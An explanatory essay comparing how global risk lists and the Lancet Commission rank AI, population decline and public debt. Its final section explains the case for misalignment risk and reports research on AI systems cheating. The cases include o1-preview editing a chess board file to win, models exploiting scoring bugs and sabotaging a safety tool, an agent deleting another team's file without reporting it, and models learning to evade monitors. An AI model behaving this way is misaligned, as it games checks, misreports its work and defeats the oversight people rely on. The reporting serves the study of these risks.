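Population decline is not on the list. The World Economic Forum treats changes in fertility, ageing and migration as a "structural force", a long-term shift that can affect how fast and how far risks spread but is not itself a risk. That is close to calling it a risk factor, which is reasonable. But the Forum also classes climate change and technological acceleration as structural forces, and it still lets respondents rank extreme weather and AI, while offering no equivalent entry for falling births.

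Labour shortages are the closest entry to population decline, and they rank almost at the bottom. The Forum defines them as mismatches between the supply of labour and skills and the demand for them. A country with a growing population can be short of nurses, so a respondent could give this entry a low score of 2 and still be very worried about depopulation. Pensions and care for the elderly come under a separate entry on inadequate public services, which ranks 20th over two years and 21st over ten.

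### What a perception survey can and cannot show

A survey like this is good evidence of what influential people worry about, which matters because they control a lot of money and policy, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the risks are.

The World Economic Forum asks about "likely impact" without asking for a probability, so each respondent has to decide whether to allow for one. One person might give an asteroid strike a 7 because it would be devastating, while another might give it a 1 because it almost certainly won't happen. Most respondents seem to have taken probability into account, since the entry that includes asteroids and volcanic eruptions ranks last over ten years.

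The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who rates a bad recession 5 can rate human extinction only 1.4 times as high. Cox found the same problem with risk matrices, which can make very different risks look similar. All 33 average ten-year scores fall between roughly 3.5 and 6, so neighbouring scores typically differ by less than a tenth of a point, and it matters little whether debt ranks 16th or 17th.

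The respondents also do not represent the world, or even the relevant experts. The Forum draws them from its own network. About 38 per cent work in business, 37 per cent live in Europe and only 6 per cent live in Eastern Asia. Each could rate all 33 risks, most of which must lie outside their field. Opinions also change quickly. Crime and illicit economic activity fell 14 places on the ten-year list in one year, and the danger from organised crime in the 2030s is unlikely to have shrunk that much in that time.

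Respondents ranked pollution above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons on both the two-year list (9th against 28th) and the ten-year list (10th against 20th). That order is defensible if the question is about near-term harm, because pollution does damage every year and nuclear war may not happen, but someone asking about extinction would reverse it.

The Forum also surveys more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, who each choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries, including Germany, and in the top five in 20. Debt ranked second in Finland and Czechia. Labour shortages, nearly last on the worldwide lists, ranked second in Croatia and Greece, where populations are shrinking.

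### Ord's table of probabilities

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are much narrower, covering only the chance that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put that chance at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His figure for all existential risks together was 1 in 6, so AI accounts for more than half of the total.

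The figure for nuclear war covers only the chance of a war that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The same restriction explains why debt and birth rates are missing, and it would exclude a sovereign default even if one were certain. *What could go wrong?* (Jehn, 2025), a review of lists of catastrophes, gives Ord's main categories as asteroids, volcanoes, stellar explosions, nuclear weapons, climate change, environmental damage, pandemics, AI and global authoritarianism.

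These are one philosopher's judgements, and other forecasters' estimates for AI differ widely. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, and said their purpose was to show "the right order of magnitude". They could therefore be several times too high or too low. If his estimate for AI were ten times too high, the true chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe would be 1 in 100. That is lower than his estimate for engineered pandemics, but still ten times his estimates for nuclear war and climate change.

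In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed four of the largest risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because projected emissions were lower and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He thought the nuclear risk had risen, because international tension had grown, a new arms race was possible and funding for work to prevent one had collapsed. The news on pandemics was mixed, since COVID-19 had exposed serious weaknesses but also sped up vaccine development.

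Ord's view of AI was mixed too. Researchers had been training systems by reward to pursue goals, then moved towards language models, which at first did not behave like agents. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said the risk had gone from speculative to serious. Language models had begun to pursue goals and sometimes to deceive people, which he attributed to reinforcement learning, the same training by reward used on the earlier systems. In The Generalist's interview *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, also given since the book came out, he still put the total risk this century at about 1 in 6.

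*Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a study of solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI, reaches a similar order in a different way. It concludes that AI probably poses the greatest catastrophic and existential risk of the four, and finds it the hardest to predict. This combination is a reason for some caution about the ranking, because Cremer and Kemp complain that people most easily imagine the worst about hazards nobody has yet observed.

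### Government assessments

In 2022 the United States Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND, an American policy research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress chose these six hazards, so the omission of debt and population decline does not show that they are harmless. Willis and colleagues explicitly allow for slow worldwide harm, and their definition could have covered either.

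Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, welcomes the assessment but would add more risks to its list. He had earlier warned of catastrophes that emerge from a complex and connected world, such as financial meltdown. The law requires an update at least every ten years, which he thinks is not often enough.

Willis and colleagues decided not to rank the six risks by probability, arguing that putting such different numbers in one column would hide more than it revealed. They report numbers where the evidence allows it. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 500 over the 30-year period. An asteroid three kilometres across, large enough to cause worldwide devastation, hits Earth about once in ten million years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. Willis and colleagues give no figure for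 AI.

They instead asked the same questions about each hazard. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes health and people's control over their surroundings. They also charted the hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. Unlike the World Economic Forum, they plotted unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities that does not share human aims, separately from AI's effects on existing risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

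They found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling. They add that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability. Over the next decade, they expect the risk from asteroids and volcanoes to hold steady or fall. The other four risks appear to be growing, though they could not judge by how much for AI. They list ways to respond to and recover from each hazard except AI, for which they put "not applicable" because they could not say what the world would be recovering from.

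This seems an honest way to report such uneven evidence. But an official with one budget for all six hazards still has to divide it, and will rank them privately if nobody publishes a ranking.

National risk assessments cover some of the same risks. Jehn summarises a review of assessments from five countries. Switzerland's is the most thorough, covering AI, climate change, near-Earth objects, geomagnetic storms, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The United Kingdom's covers most of these but not near-Earth objects. The Dutch, Canadian and New Zealand assessments are less complete, though all five countries include climate change and pandemics.

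Jehn also describes an Australian study in which researchers used the Swiss method of weighing both likelihood and consequences. They found that some global catastrophes had a far higher expected yearly harm than many familiar threats, such as floods and fires. A government that ranks threats by how often they happen would place those floods and fires above the global catastrophes.

Population appears in a UK Ministry of Defence study of global trends to 2055, which lists "demographic pressure" among six drivers of change. The ministry rates competition between great powers as having the most impact, and AI as causing the most uncertainty. *The Risk Landscape Chart*, a World Academy of Art and Science comparison of 37 reports and 11 books on global risks, notes that the ministry expects the world's population to reach 10 billion and demand for food to rise by half. Its demographic worry is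 therefore not mainly about too few births.

### Lists without an order

Some influential lists name dangers without ranking them. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. The Swedish foundation presents these as connected threats and does not rank them by importance. But the World Academy of Art and Science numbers them from one to five in its chart, so a reader could easily think AI ranked fourth.

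The foundation's AI entry is also about a different subject from Ord's, namely armies that hand decisions to machines and the arms race in autonomous weapons. A weapon that did exactly what its commander wanted could still be part of that danger, so the foundation's listing of AI is little evidence of how seriously it takes misalignment.

In May 2023, a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". They gave no probabilities, but they grouped AI with two dangers that governments already spend heavily to prevent.

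Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, arguing that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, which the statement left out, had very likely begun. Runaway AI, by contrast, seemed to them to need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They added that if the company leaders really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres.

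They also objected that people misusing AI could do the same kinds of damage well before an AI system could do it alone, and that the company leaders who signed stood to gain power from the regulation they were asking for.

The leaders' interests are a good reason to examine their proposals carefully, but they have no bearing on the size of the risk. The point about misuse shows that misalignment should not stand for every danger from AI. The argument about urgency is weaker than it was, because it relied on dangerous systems being a long way off, and models have since begun to show some of the goal-seeking and deception that Ord described in 2025. Urgency also depends on how long prevention takes, so a danger twenty years away is already urgent if the remedy will take twenty years to develop.

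Another problem with the comparison is that no single measure easily puts AI, pandemics and nuclear war at the same level. The statement sets *extinction* from AI beside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, and Lazar and colleagues touch on this problem when they ask why the signatories focused on extinction. If only extinction counts, nuclear war seems not to belong on the list, since Ord considers it a hundred times less likely than AI to end humanity's prospects, but if the measure is deaths over the next few years, AI is the one that seems not to belong.

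Elon Musk's list is unusual because it includes both AI and birth rates. In a 2022 interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, Musk named low birth rates, religious extremism and AI as the main threats to humanity. *Elon Musk Explains The Top 3 Threats To Humanity* (Garnett, 2022) reports that he elaborated only on birth rates. He said they might be "the single biggest threat to the future of human civilization" because the problem got worse every year and he could not see it turning around.

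Musk may be right about the trend, but a persistent trend is not necessarily the biggest threat. To show that it was, he would have needed some estimate of the harm it would do and of the harm from AI. Garnett adds that American births fell by 4 per cent between 2019 and 2020, the sharpest drop in nearly fifty years, but one year's fall does little to support a claim about the future of civilisation.

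### Who lists debt and births?

Researchers on global catastrophes mostly leave out public debt and population decline. Jehn describes a 2023 review of 31 books and 7 reports. The eight risks these works named most often were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. All eight could kill a great many people directly, which debt and low fertility would not.

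When these researchers do mention debt, they tend to treat it as a risk factor. Jehn took part in an exercise in which 32 scientists proposed 96 neglected dangers and narrowed them to 15. One was a loss of state capacity, in which growing government debt, falling trust and political instability leave governments less able to cope with catastrophes. Falling birth rates were not among the 15.

People who manage pensions, insurance and investments are more likely to list population as a risk. The World Academy of Art and Science cites a 2025 survey by two American actuarial societies, in which risk managers ranked demographic shift fifth out of 23 risks. They ranked disruptive technology third, but when asked specifically about AI, they were mostly concerned about cybersecurity and faked videos. The investment firm KKR named debt sustainability and demographics among its main themes for 2024.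 It advises investors, who can lose money on a slow decline even if it is never a catastrophe.

The broadest catalogue in Jehn's review includes all three risks. It is based on a review of 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts, and lists 153 possible crises, among them uncontrolled AI, fiscal crises and the problems of an ageing population. It groups them by type but does not rank them.

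None of the lists here rates misalignment, falling births and public debt separately on one scale. Those that separate misalignment from other harms of AI, such as Ord's and RAND's, omit debt and births. Broad surveys are more likely to include debt or demographic change, but they group misalignment with lost jobs, fake videos and military accidents.

| List | Method | Horizon | AI | Population | Debt |
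|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Average severity scores from 1,105 people | 2 and 10 years | 30th, then 5th; all harms together | No; labour shortages 29th, then 32nd | 16th, then 17th; includes private debt |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher's probabilities | 100 years | 1st; unaligned AI only | No | No |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Review of research; no ranking | 30 years | Yes; unaligned AI shown separately | No | No |
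| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | In-house analysis of trends | To 2055 | Yes, within technology | Yes, as demographic pressure | Not one of its six drivers |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Expert essays; no ranking | None stated | Military uses | No | No |
| Actuarial societies, 2025 | Survey of risk managers | None stated | Within disruptive technology, 3rd | 5th, as demographic shift | Not in the top five |
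| Catalogue of 153 crises, 2024 | Documents and interviews; no ranking | None stated | Yes, as uncontrolled AI | Yes, as ageing | Yes, as fiscal crises |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | One sentence with signatures | None stated | Yes, extinction only | No | No |
| Musk, 2022 | Remarks in an interview | None stated | Yes | Yes; possibly the biggest threat | No |

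## How did the Lancet Commission measure AI on the same scale as obesity and ageing?

The World Economic Forum compares risks by asking people to score them from 1 to 7. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 experts set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, tried to count the harm instead. In October 2026 it published figures for malicious AI, nuclear war, obesity and unhealthy ageing, all measured in years of healthy life.

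The Commission's two chairs are Christopher Murray, who founded the Global Burden of Disease study, which counts illness and death worldwide, and Natalia Kanem, who used to run the United Nations Population Fund. In the Stanford Medicine interview *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray recalls starting the Commission when COVID-19, climate change and the invasion of Ukraine had everyone's attention. He wanted to know whether those were the only three dangers worth worrying about. He says AI was on the list from the first discussions, and that there was "a lot of giggling".

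### Healthy years that action could save

The unit is the DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs. Living for 20 years with an illness that takes away a tenth of a person's health counts as two.

For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future between 2025 and 2100 and took the difference. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the result "expected amenable" DALYs, where "amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C, and the difference between them is 1.89 billion DALYs. This figure excludes the harm from 1.8°C of warming, because that harm happens in both futures.

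The full gap between the two futures probably overstates what new policies could achieve. If the world is already heading for a point halfway between the best and worst futures for obesity, new policies can gain only half the gap.

Murray says the commissioners debated whether it was reasonable to look as far ahead as 2100. Climate researchers settled the matter by pointing out that carbon emitted now will have effects for two or three centuries. But a count that stops in 2100 leaves out most of that time. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) reports that, without sharp cuts in emissions, health losses would keep compounding after 2100.

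### Which threats qualified

The Commission considered hundreds of threats and kept 17. According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026), a Greek report on the launch, to be included a threat had to be capable of causing at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and governments, funders or industry had to be able to do something substantial about it.

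Asteroids and supervolcanoes are missing because they are unlikely to strike this century, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Megnevezték a két fenyegetést, amely az emberiség végét okozhatja* (2026). The exclusion looks reasonable. RAND's rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years means a chance of about 1 in 200 over 75 years. At those odds, an eruption would have to take 40 healthy years from each of five billion people for its expected loss to reach a billion DALYs.

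The Commission also left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use. Murray says immune systems would have no defence against them. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from an American policy institute, gives the reason as "too early to include". That reason is harder to reconcile with the Commission's inclusion of AI, since no AI catastrophe has happened either. The Commission had to rely on forecasters' judgement for AI, so it seems to have applied its data test fairly flexibly.

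The Commission arranges the results as a pyramid. It puts malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict at the top, as the two threats it thinks could cause human extinction by 2100. The next level contains 15 "major catastrophic threats", each expected to cause more than a billion DALYs. The base contains the many other causes of ill health.

### The figures

Most of the figures below, and all the ranges, come from an Italian blog post, *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, on beppegrillo.it. The climate figure comes from The Tribune's report, and the aid figure comes from a Russian-language MixNews article, *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (2026).

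| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 (billions) | Range (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.47–28.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.34–13.0 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 | 6.38–10.6 |
| Climate change | 1.89 | |
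| Cuts in international health aid | up to 1.5 | |

The other eight are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, conventional conflict, alcohol, high blood pressure, natural pandemics and smoking.

The obesity figure is about 46 times the roughly half a billion DALYs lost to COVID-19, though it is spread over 75 years. The Commission expects all disease and injury to cause the loss of 246 billion DALYs between now and 2100. MixNews mistakenly gives that number as the combined toll of the 17 threats, which the Commission puts only at tens of billions, according to The Tribune. Origo points out that the figures for the separate threats cannot simply be added up, because one person can suffer from several of them at once. For example, a poor man with little schooling who dies of a heart attack could be counted under education, inequality, obesity and blood pressure.

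The range of the AI estimate, from zero to 15.6 billion, matters more than its central figure. At the top of that range, AI would rank above the central figure for inequality and just below the one for education, while at zero it would rank last. Even 15.6 billion is below the lowest value for obesity, so CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* is wrong to describe the two as about the same. But it correctly says that researchers have decades of data on weight and disease, while the AI estimate is theoretical because no malicious AI event "of a truly global magnitude" has occurred.

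The nuclear figure is also an average over wars that may never happen. The Commission estimates that action could prevent 133 million deaths, but this is not a prediction of a war of that size. A roughly 2.7 per cent chance of a war that killed five billion people would give the same number.

### Why people read the figures as a ranking

An editorial published with the report says the goal is to encourage action on all the threats, not to rank them. In UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100*, Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist on the Commission, says the figures show policymakers which threats may arise and how much change is realistically possible.

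Journalists ranked the threats anyway, in different orders. MixNews sorted them by DALYs, which put obesity first and AI fourth. UNN, relaying a Guardian report, said AI and nuclear conflict "top a list" of 17, which follows the order of the pyramid.

It is understandable that readers rank the threats, since the Commission gives each one a number in the same unit. The launch session was subtitled "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action", and its organisers said the measure was meant for comparing threats. CSIS's page says that education, inequality and obesity "rank surprisingly high". A reader using the figures to set priorities would do better to consider both the DALY ranking and the pyramid, since the DALYs show how much health is at stake on average and the pyramid shows which threats could end everything.

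### What "malicious use" includes

The AI entry covers more than its name suggests. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the report on several ways people could use AI to do harm, including designing bioweapons and attacking hospitals and banks with ransomware. It then quotes a "final pathway" of "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The Commission describes AI systems that create their own subgoals and end up seeking to disempower or eliminate humans, especially if they gain access to financial networks or infrastructure.

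That is misalignment, and it needs no malicious user. The 10.4 billion therefore covers both misuse and misalignment, with no published split between them, so it is not the Commission's estimate for misalignment alone. AI risk also overlaps with nuclear war. The report lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI, and AI's use of nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could start.

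In the Stanford interview, Murray says that bioweapons worry everyone he talks to who is close to the leading AI companies, but that there are proposed remedies, such as regulating and monitoring sales of the ingredients. He calls alignment "the one that's really hard", because the companies are trying but say that competition with China stops anyone slowing down. This is a problem for the Commission's measure, because if misalignment is harder to prevent than misuse, it will contribute less to an *amenable* loss, even if it is just as likely to kill everyone.

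### A check on the AI figure

For AI and nuclear war, the Commission combined the judgements of specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The two groups disagreed widely about AI. The report cites estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which were about 3 per cent from AI specialists and 0.4 per cent from forecasters.

Some simple arithmetic, which is illustrative and not the Commission's own, shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose that an AI catastrophe killed 9 billion people around the middle of the century, and that each of them lost 40 healthy years before 2100:

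9 billion people × 40 years = 360 billion DALYs

The specialists' 3 per cent chance of this gives an expected loss of 10.8 billion DALYs, and the forecasters' 0.4 per cent chance gives about 1.4 billion. The first is very close to the Commission's 10.4 billion, though that could be a coincidence, since the Commission's figure also covers disasters short of extinction and should exclude whatever part of the risk nobody can prevent. On the forecasters' probability, AI would fall below climate change and only just pass the billion-DALY test.

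AI would equal obesity in DALYs if the probability of extinction were 6.4 per cent. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI would put it well ahead, at 36 billion DALYs, if every catastrophe he counts killed everyone, which his definition does not require. Murray told Stanford that it probably doesn't matter whether the risk of extinction is 1, 5 or 10 per cent, because any of them would be serious. That is a fair reason to pay attention to AI, but the difference matters a great deal in a table of DALYs, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability.

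The figure of 40 years is also a guess. The Commission's nuclear figures come to about 70 DALYs per death, perhaps because famine kills many children and leaves survivors in poor health. Using 70 years instead of 40 would raise the results to 18.9 billion and 2.5 billion.

Stopping the count at 2100 also makes a late catastrophe look small. If everyone died in 2090, each person would lose at most ten healthy years before 2100, for a total of 90 billion DALYs. A 3 per cent chance of that would count as 2.7 billion, a quarter of the earlier result for the same number of deaths. The usual convention for DALYs reduces this effect by counting all of a victim's lost years at the date of death, but it still leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

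The count could instead run for another century and include those people, depending on how much weight future lives deserve. With 9 billion people alive throughout, a 3 per cent chance of extinction would add an expected loss of 27 billion years. AI might still not overtake obesity, because the extra century would also add about 31 billion DALYs to obesity's total if the gap between its best and worst futures stayed at its average size. But people can keep working on obesity, and Murray is already hopeful about the new weight-loss drugs. If obesity were solved by 2100, AI would overtake it by about 2146.

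### What happened to falling births and public debt

When *The Lancet* announced the Commission in December 2022, population was on the agenda. IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), from Murray's institute at the University of Washington, lists "demographic changes and inverted population pyramids" beside pandemics, climate change and conflict. An inverted pyramid is a population with more old people than young ones. Murray said researchers had done less work on this threat, including how it would affect countries "fiscally and economically and socially". According to Down To Earth's *Lancet’s new commission aims to tackle potential public health threats* (2022), he and Kanem also cited it as one reason for looking so far ahead, because such trends take decades to change.

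Of the final 17 threats, only unhealthy ageing comes close to population decline. This category covers the healthy years that old people lose to illness and frailty, which would be a problem even in a country with a steady birth rate. Neither the launch page nor the press coverage explains why the wider subject was dropped.

The Commission's projections include population decline as background. They show world population peaking at about 9.5 billion in 2064 and then falling, while sub-Saharan Africa's share rises from 15.3 per cent to about 36.7 per cent by 2100. When Murray talks about population as a danger, he means growth. He says most women in Niger still have six children and income per head there has hardly changed since 1950, so far more people will be exposed to malaria and pneumonia.

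DALYs would be a poor measure of depopulation. They record illness and early death among people who exist, so a country with fewer births will eventually have fewer DALYs, even if nobody is healthier. Origo reports that the Commission lists slower population growth as one way better education would reduce the burden of disease. A fall in births could therefore count as an improvement, unless it made the remaining people sicker, for instance by leaving too few workers to pay for their care.

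Public debt is not among the 17 either, and it was not a named item on the 2022 agenda. The nearest entry is the decline in international health aid, which could cause up to 1.5 billion DALYs, about 70 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. That figure gives some idea of the harm that can follow when governments cut one fairly small budget, but it cannot show how much of the harm is due to debt, because it would be the same whatever the reason for the cuts.

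## How could misaligned AI do lasting harm, and what is the evidence?

The Lancet Commission describes a loss of control to misaligned AI as a final pathway to disaster, and Ord thinks it is the likeliest cause of an existential catastrophe. The usual argument for this has five steps:

1. AI systems become more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Some of them acquire aims that nobody intended.
3. Those aims give the systems reasons to gain resources and avoid correction.
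4. The safeguards against them fail.
5. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses control of its future.

Every step must hold for a catastrophe to happen, so a critic needs to refute only one. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity might survive, which they call survival stories.

| Survival story | What happens | Which step fails | Main difficulty |
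|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Growing capability | Fast recent progress, with a great deal of money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Growing capability | Everyone must agree, though each country and company gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity | Unintended aims, or the conflict that follows from them | People and AI systems compete for resources and control |
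| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Failure of safeguards | The safeguards must work almost perfectly for a very long time |

Cappelen and colleagues define an extremely powerful system as one capable of threatening humanity's survival, so none of the stories covers the last step on its own. Someone who thinks no AI could ever pose such a threat would have to count that as a technical plateau.

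Humanity needs only one story to come true. To find the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, judging each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have already failed:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

If each of the four stories has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of destruction is about 66 per cent. It falls to 6.25 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance, and to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed, each needs a chance of more than 68 per cent to bring the chance of destruction below 1 per cent.

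If alignment has failed, AI systems are already in conflict with people and will be harder to oversee. Anyone who forgets this and judges oversight as if the systems were cooperative will underestimate the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues also look ahead a few thousand years. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's power to make meaningful choices. They leave out futures in which AI systems govern but allow people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, which Ord might count as a permanent loss of potential. Their results therefore can't be compared with the Lancet Commission's figures for 2100.

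### Will AI become capable enough?

AI progress may plateau for technical reasons. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising, and some researchers doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan well. Developers may also run short of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these difficulties might delay AI for decades but are less likely to hold it back for thousands of years. They add that even AI with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if people put millions of such systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy.

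Recent evidence shows fast but uneven progress. In early 2025, TIME reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored as well as the world's 197th-best competitive programmer. Yet later that year, the best AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) could complete only 2.5 per cent of the freelance jobs in a test by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. A year later, the best agents did passable work on about a fifth of them, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Agents still fail at most of these jobs, so they have not overtaken people on this measure, but an eightfold improvement in a year gives little support to predictions of a plateau.

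A cultural plateau would need a lasting worldwide ban. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways to get one, since it could persuade governments of the danger and give them an obvious moment to act. They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety work could backfire. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one does certain good and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near-accident to argue for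 restrictions.

### Where unintended aims could come from

Cappelen and colleagues point out that humanity would survive an AI system that cared only about obscure mathematics, as long as it had no reason to interfere with people. They doubt that such indifference would last. AI systems use electricity, land and materials that people also want. A system with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if somebody switches the system off or changes the goal, so it has a reason to resist both. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring power. Also, a laboratory whose system ignored humanity and did nothing useful would build another.

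This reasoning concerns what a capable system with lasting goals would do, and is not evidence that training creates systems with the wrong goals. The best evidence for that comes from reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming in which a system cheats to get a high score.

In early 2025, Palisade Research asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. TIME describes a game that one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, was losing. The model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. Older models tried such tricks only when the researchers prompted them to, but o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so without prompting. Both were among the first language models to undergo large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

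METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) makes it less likely that these systems had simply misunderstood the request. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, caught several of them exploiting bugs in its scoring code. When it asked the models about cheating, they disavowed it and showed that they knew users would not want it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, concluded that agents sometimes cheat even while referring to instructions not to.

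An experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that cheating can spread into worse behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains that researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and hide them, though nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming, so chatting with it would not have revealed the problem.

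The same experiment also produced a somewhat reassuring result. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, it still cheated, but its deception and sabotage fell dramatically. Strict warnings against cheating increased both. The proposed explanation is that a model that learns to cheat when cheating is forbidden also learns to break other rules. The researchers deliberately set up the conditions for cheating, so the experiment shows that misalignment can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary products.

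### How often agents cheat

The American AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives comparable cheating rates for 20 models, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free shared storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

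The rates below come from Gray Swan's tracker and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
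| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rate is not a fixed property of AI, since it ranges from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent among Google's models alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model attempted to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that training methods matter a good deal. This is encouraging because developers choose those methods.

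Cheating rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in the autumn of 2026, they ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. Even a model that cheated in only 0.8 per cent of runs would cheat 8,000 times in a million runs.

A low rate may also mean that a model has got better at hiding what it does. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models can learn during training that the most efficient way to earn a reward is to evade the monitors. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a model from an honest one by its score.

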